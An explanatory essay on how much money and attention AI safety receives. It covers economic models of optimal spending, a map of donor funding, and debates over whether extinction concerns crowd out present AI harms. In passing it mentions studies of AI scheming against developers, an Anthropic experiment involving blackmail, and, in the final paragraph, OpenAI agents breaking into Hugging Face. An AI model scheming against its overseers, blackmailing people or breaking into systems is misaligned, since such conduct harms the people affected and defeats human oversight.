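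Pandemic prevention is a closer match for AI safety, since both fields try to prevent rare disasters that could kill billions. Most of the $130 billion would do little against an engineered pandemic, because it pays for things such as vaccines against known diseases or protection against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. 80,000 Hours thinks less than $100 million a year goes to the measures that seem most effective in the worst cases. AI safety's total would also shrink under such a strict standard, because some of it pays for work that has little to do with extinction. And if pandemic prevention is badly underfunded, as 80,000 Hours believes, AI safety could match its funding and still not have enough.

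The most quoted comparison is between safety funding and the money going into AI itself. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writes that the companies' investment in safety roles looks like a "rounding error" next to their spending on making their systems more powerful. American private investment in AI was more than 500 times philanthropic funding for safety in 2025.

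But that ratio depends heavily on what one counts. Much of the $285.9 billion went to companies that aren't trying to build superintelligence. Inside Anthropic, in the one week for which figures exist, other research and development used about 16 times as much computing power as safety did. That is a much smaller ratio, though Anthropic probably does better than most. Almost anything also looks small beside private AI investment. The US government's contracts and grants for AI of every kind came to about $20.4 billion over the twelve years to 2024, or 7% of what private investors put in during 2025.

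A low ratio proves little until someone shows what the ratio should be. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time. Both figures are judgements about what would be prudent, and neither was calculated from how much risk those resources would remove.

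The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gets closer to such a calculation by modeling a company that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on stronger models, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. A regulator lets the company move computing power into safety as long as customers don't lose too much. With a moderate limit on customers' losses, and most of the extra safety work done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

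If those numbers were right, 5% would be far too little. But Gan describes them as a scenario built from judgements about risk, and the model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous. The limit on customers' losses is also an assumption, so the model can't determine how much society ought to give up. It is mainly about whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on stronger models.

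### Can economics supply the right amount?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, that could justify spending 5–10% of national income every year, provided the spending reduced the risk.

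Allowing for the chance that it doesn't work leads to a simple formula. Let s be the share of income a country spends on reducing the risk. Then, at the best level of spending,

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones tries an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a value of 180 years of average consumption for a person's remaining life. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk. The reasoning is similar to the importance, tractability and neglectedness formula, except that Jones compares spending the next dollar on the risk with ordinary consumption rather than with another good cause.

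Jones then ran the full model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. These runs gave no weight to future generations, and adding even a modest weight raised the average to 18.4%.

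One percent of US national income is more than $310 billion a year, over 200 times what philanthropists worldwide may commit to AI safety in 2026. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones declined to name an exact figure but said it "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The weak point is the assumption about how effective spending would be. Each run randomly sets the share of avoidable risk that spending a full year's national income would eliminate, from none to 99%, and no experiment supports that range. A field of a few thousand people also couldn't spend $310 billion on research, since that would be around $100 million per person.

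Spending can also include lost income. Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of national income, mostly by forgoing economic activity, to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. By the same logic, the income a country loses by developing AI more slowly would count as spending, so Jones's result can support a slowdown as easily as a bigger research budget.

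In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They find that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid disaster. But this figure assumes that the payment would remove the danger completely, and no one is offering that guarantee.

Jones's argument is the stronger of the two because it allows for the possibility that spending won't reduce the risk. It gives anyone who puts the risk near 1% and thinks that effort can reduce it appreciably good reason to think present spending is too low. Someone who rejects either assumption can accept all of the mathematics and still conclude that the right amount to spend is nothing.

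### When would AI safety stop being neglected?

The most demanding test proposed in the 2023 discussion was that AI safety should look like the campaign against climate change or the American effort to deter a war over Taiwan. By that standard, governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and laws alone. Many others would help because it was their job, and there would be backup plans in case the main approach failed. AI safety is nowhere near this. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has about £66 million a year.

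Another participant gave 15,000 full-time scientists as an example of a clear threshold, without endorsing that number, and the field is still well short of it. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it also needs a justification. The $10 billion threshold from the comparison with pandemics at least has one, and AI safety is about a seventh of the way there.

By a much lower standard, AI safety stops being neglected once it is no longer so short of people that it is the best cause for anyone to work on, whatever their talents. It may already meet that standard. A gifted vaccine designer who would make a mediocre AI researcher now has a good reason to stay in biology, even if AI is the bigger danger.

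Someone else wanted to keep calling the problem neglected until good solutions were on course to arrive in time, or until governments and companies could reliably hold off dangerous systems. Either would be a good reason to stop worrying, but this standard measures success rather than effort. The world could spend heavily on alignment and still fail, and it would be odd to call the problem neglected then.

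The most useful test is whether governments put safety first when it conflicts with another goal, such as winning a race. This is harder to do by accident than meeting a spending target. The American government briefly made Anthropic withdraw two models, but no government has slowed its own country's AI industry to keep control of future systems.

The participant who proposed that test also said that AI safety had always had far more media coverage than people working on it, and warned against mistaking the coverage for work on the problem. The example given was Covid-19, which probably killed more than 20 million people and dominated the news for two years. The US Congress then turned down a plan to prevent the next pandemic. The remark still holds. Even if the field has 3,000 people, Jacob Coxon's resignation posts drew over 30,000 views for each of them.

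## Does the risk already get too much attention?

Critics of the field cite the same institutes and sums as evidence that extinction from AI gets too much attention. Some say that rich donors manufactured the concern, and others that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Most of the money does exist, but its source doesn't show whether the danger is real. Studies have found little sign that the concern displaces attention to current harms, though the evidence is stronger for the public than for governments. The complaint that people in the field mostly listen to each other is better supported.

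### The $2.879 billion map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years tracking the groups that warn of an AI catastrophe. In October 2026 she published a map of their funding, which totals $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving.

That share is about $2.04 billion, and roughly half of it seems to be a forecast. Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and it had distributed part of that by October. Without the 2026 money, the map's total would be below $1.9 billion.

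Funders other than Coefficient account for about $835 million. In an earlier post, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that two summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, and that $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion were closer. If the new map includes the institute's cryptocurrency gift at the same value, the gift makes up four-fifths of the $835 million. The institute probably got only about $500 million for the coins, so the map's total would then be about $165 million too high.

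However, the map's five components leave out some of the large funders that Manifund lists, such as Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. The map also omits spending by governments and AI companies. One of the field's own databases lists $3.5 billion in grants since 2007, so Weiss-Blatt's total is about right. That total is about 1% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone.

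A rival figure is much less reliable. The Bull Moose Project, an American political group, claims that a network centred on Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s report of these numbers deceptive. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion across all its causes since 2014, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), and much of that went to causes such as global health. The $5.9 billion almost certainly includes a lot of money unrelated to AI.

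### Did donors manufacture the concern?

Weiss-Blatt thinks the field is top-down, "not a grassroots movement". David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, went further in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he used her earlier research to argue that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

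Coefficient replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also "poses some unprecedented risks". It said that leaders across the political spectrum shared that view and that it funded nonpartisan work.

The poll is poor evidence for Sacks's claim, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their philanthropists. If donors' money had made the public afraid, Americans would presumably fear what the donors fear. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

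Donors now pay for efforts to persuade the public about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, and 1.6 million for a single video it paid someone else to make. The YouTuber Drew Spartz rescued a failing video about an Anthropic experiment by changing "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. The video then got 10 million views.

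This is advertising, and some of it is sensational, but the campaign is a recent change of strategy and the concern is much older. In 2014 the four best-known institutes probably had less than $10 million between them. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined more than a decade ago to work on global public health. He says he was initially sceptical of its interest in AI, so by his account the argument persuaded the funder.

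Some people outside Sacks's side of politics are also suspicious of the donors. In October 2026 Josh Marshall, founder of the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, published *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* there. He was struck that effective altruists and people with similar ideas are everywhere among both those building AI and those warning about it.

### What the source of the money can show

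Adelstein replies to Sacks that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". That is right, because whether an AI system would resist being shut down depends on the system, not on who funds the people worried about it. If rich backers were enough to discredit a view, Sacks's view would be discredited too, since he is a venture capitalist and the industry's super PAC launched with more than $100 million.

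Funding does affect how much weight to give to agreement among organisations, though. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes hundreds of them, but if one funder chose most of them partly because they already took the danger seriously, their agreement adds little to the funder's own opinion. A researcher who set out to show that the risk was negligible would probably also have fewer places to apply for a grant.

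The best evidence that the worry isn't just a product of philanthropy therefore comes from people who don't depend on donors like Moskovitz for their living. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had long been famous when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The machine learning researchers surveyed that year, who gave a median risk of 5%, mostly work on topics other than AI risk. They could all still be wrong about the danger.

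### The case that extinction talk crowds out present harms

The Noema essay, by four AI researchers, gives the clearest version of the distraction argument. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. So if extinction becomes a global priority, something else has to stop being one. The researchers fear it will be surveillance, biased decisions or the effects of AI on workers.

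They also argue that rules written for a superintelligence may be bad rules for today. Banning companies from publishing their models, for instance, might keep a dangerous system away from careless users, but it would also make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and help the largest companies keep their lead.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), adds that warnings of extinction help the industry because they imply that its products are immensely powerful, which attracts investors and encourages governments to race China for them. It argues that the debate then narrows to whether AI should go faster or slower. Technologists replace nurses in that debate, though nurses could say whether a system belongs on their ward. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, excerpted by AI Now Institute, similarly complained that a homogeneous group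 of executives dominated the discussion.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that multiplying even a 1% risk of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives a number so large that any present injustice looks unimportant beside it. They add that the probability is only somebody's opinion, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by tossing the coin. They also argue that safety research lets companies look responsible without answering for the harm they do now.

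The complaint about made-up probabilities is fair, since researchers' answers change a great deal with the wording of the question. But the case for concern doesn't depend on valuing future generations. The economist Charles Jones gave them no weight in his main estimate of how much to spend on reducing the risk.

Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks are real, and the Noema article says some research on extinction should continue. Their dispute with the field is mainly about how much priority these risks should get.

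The argument also needs evidence that the crowding out happens. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the argument into steps and finds each one doubtful. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for why investment in AI and talk of extinction rose together. Even if the talk increased investment, that wouldn't show that it led people to neglect present harms.

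### What happened after the spring of 2023

The spring of 2023 was a natural test of whether attention to extinction risk affects interest in present harms. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and hundreds of people signed the statement on extinction. Later that year, someone who works on AI governance and leans towards the extinction camp examined the effect in a study posted on an online forum.

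Governments differed in how much attention they gave to present harms. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But at the British government's summit in November, three of the four sessions on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy and rights. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with present harms.

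The study also estimated whether Google searches about existential risk drew searches away from 14 other topics.

| Estimated effect of more interest in existential risk | Topics |
|---|---|
| Clear increase | Algorithmic Justice League; the linguist and AI critic Emily Bender |
| Clear decrease | Copyright; AI ethics |
| No clear effect | The other ten, including algorithmic bias and Timnit Gebru |

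The decreases were small, and searches for both copyright and AI ethics were higher after the spring than before it. The method also assumes that nothing else raised or lowered the two kinds of search together, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news. The author admits the evidence is weak.

The funding evidence is easier to interpret. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant, which covered five years. It also gave $1.1 million to the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

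So AI ethics didn't lose its funding that year. The funding may have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have, and a few months is a short time for foundations to change course. Müller and Spielkamp are right that extinction risk gets far more money, but that doesn't show that the money was taken from AI ethics. Coefficient's other large causes are global health and animal welfare, so if it stopped funding AI safety, mosquito nets would probably gain more than AI ethics.

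In 2025 the British government decided to steer its AI institute away from bias but not from alignment. That decision is better evidence for the critics, though nobody has shown that worry about extinction was the reason.

### Does reading about extinction make people care less about bias?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best experiments on the question, three online surveys run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they differed in content but not in writing quality.

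Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't lower their rating of AI's capacity to cause present harms, which rose slightly in the first survey. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

One result in the second survey pointed the other way. People who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. They then repeated the test on 4,800 new people and found no effect, so the drop was probably due to chance.

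These are careful experiments, but the paper's title overstates what they show. The participants read a handful of headlines, while the public has seen them for years. More importantly, a person can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

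Extinction talk could also hurt work on present harms by provoking a backlash. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the subject, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. If officials reject everything with "AI safety" in its name, they could also drop rules against biased software. Neither the forum study nor the experiments measured this effect.

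### Does the field mostly listen to itself?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes this charge, and the magazine is unusually close to the people it criticizes because Coefficient is its main funder. Many AI safety researchers share funders, offices and friends in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They often publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, and skip academic journals. Newcomers have to win the trust of existing members to join the forum's more selective offshoot for alignment research, even if they work on alignment professionally.

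Some drawbacks of this attention are visible. Academics who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming (when an AI system secretly works against its developers) with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and saw it where it wasn't. People who already expect AI to scheme might similarly misread an odd answer as evidence of it.

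The field's main defence is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in a bad state, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Researchers throughout machine learning, not just in safety, now post their work online before peer review. The field had to build its own institutions partly because, until recently, most academics thought it was too strange to join.

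That helps explain why the field became closed, but it is a weaker reason for it to stay closed. In 2023 David Krueger, who has worked on AI safety inside universities, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Researchers who take that view give up the chance to be corrected by people they don't know.

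Researchers can publish quickly and still face scrutiny. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which researchers would have to share their materials so that outsiders could check the results. Academic interest is growing too. Jacob Tsimerman is recruiting mathematicians from outside the old network, although Coefficient pays for their institute.

The field's insularity is a good reason to discount its consensus, especially on matters of judgement such as the probability of extinction, but a weaker reason to doubt results that others can reproduce.

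### How both complaints can be partly right

People who say the risk gets too much attention and people who say no one takes it seriously are often talking about different things. People now talk about the risk a great deal. Axios wrote in September 2026 that an esoteric debate had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Donations have grown about fivefold in four years. Action that requires sacrifice is much rarer. A few companies have delayed some training by weeks, and no government has slowed its own AI industry to keep control of future systems.

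Even discussion of the risk is uneven. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an advocate guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

Some people on opposite sides of the argument share an objection to warnings that place little burden on AI companies. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have helped the industry more than they have restrained it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears extinction, sees "a real risk" that safety advocates are too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

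The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely the danger is. The forum study's author came to think that the argument over distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed about the size of the risk would soon agree about how much attention it deserved. In Field's survey of AI experts, one respondent thought the biggest danger was that people would dismiss catastrophe as impossible. Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

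The Noema article compares extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which is possible but too improbable to be a top priority. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, suggests the usual answer, which is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. But the probability still has to be above some minimum. Hardly any danger should come before extinction if the chance of extinction is one in a hundred, but many ordinary dangers should if the chance is one in ten million, which means about 800 expected deaths.

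The 2023 Noema article also supported its low estimate with a guess that most AI researchers didn't want anyone to halt the research or control it like nuclear weapons, and so didn't really believe in the danger. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

Their stronger argument is that there would be warning signs. AI depends on people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations. It would need them until machines had taken over that whole chain, and people could intervene at each step. But these steps are all physical, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to go through any of them.
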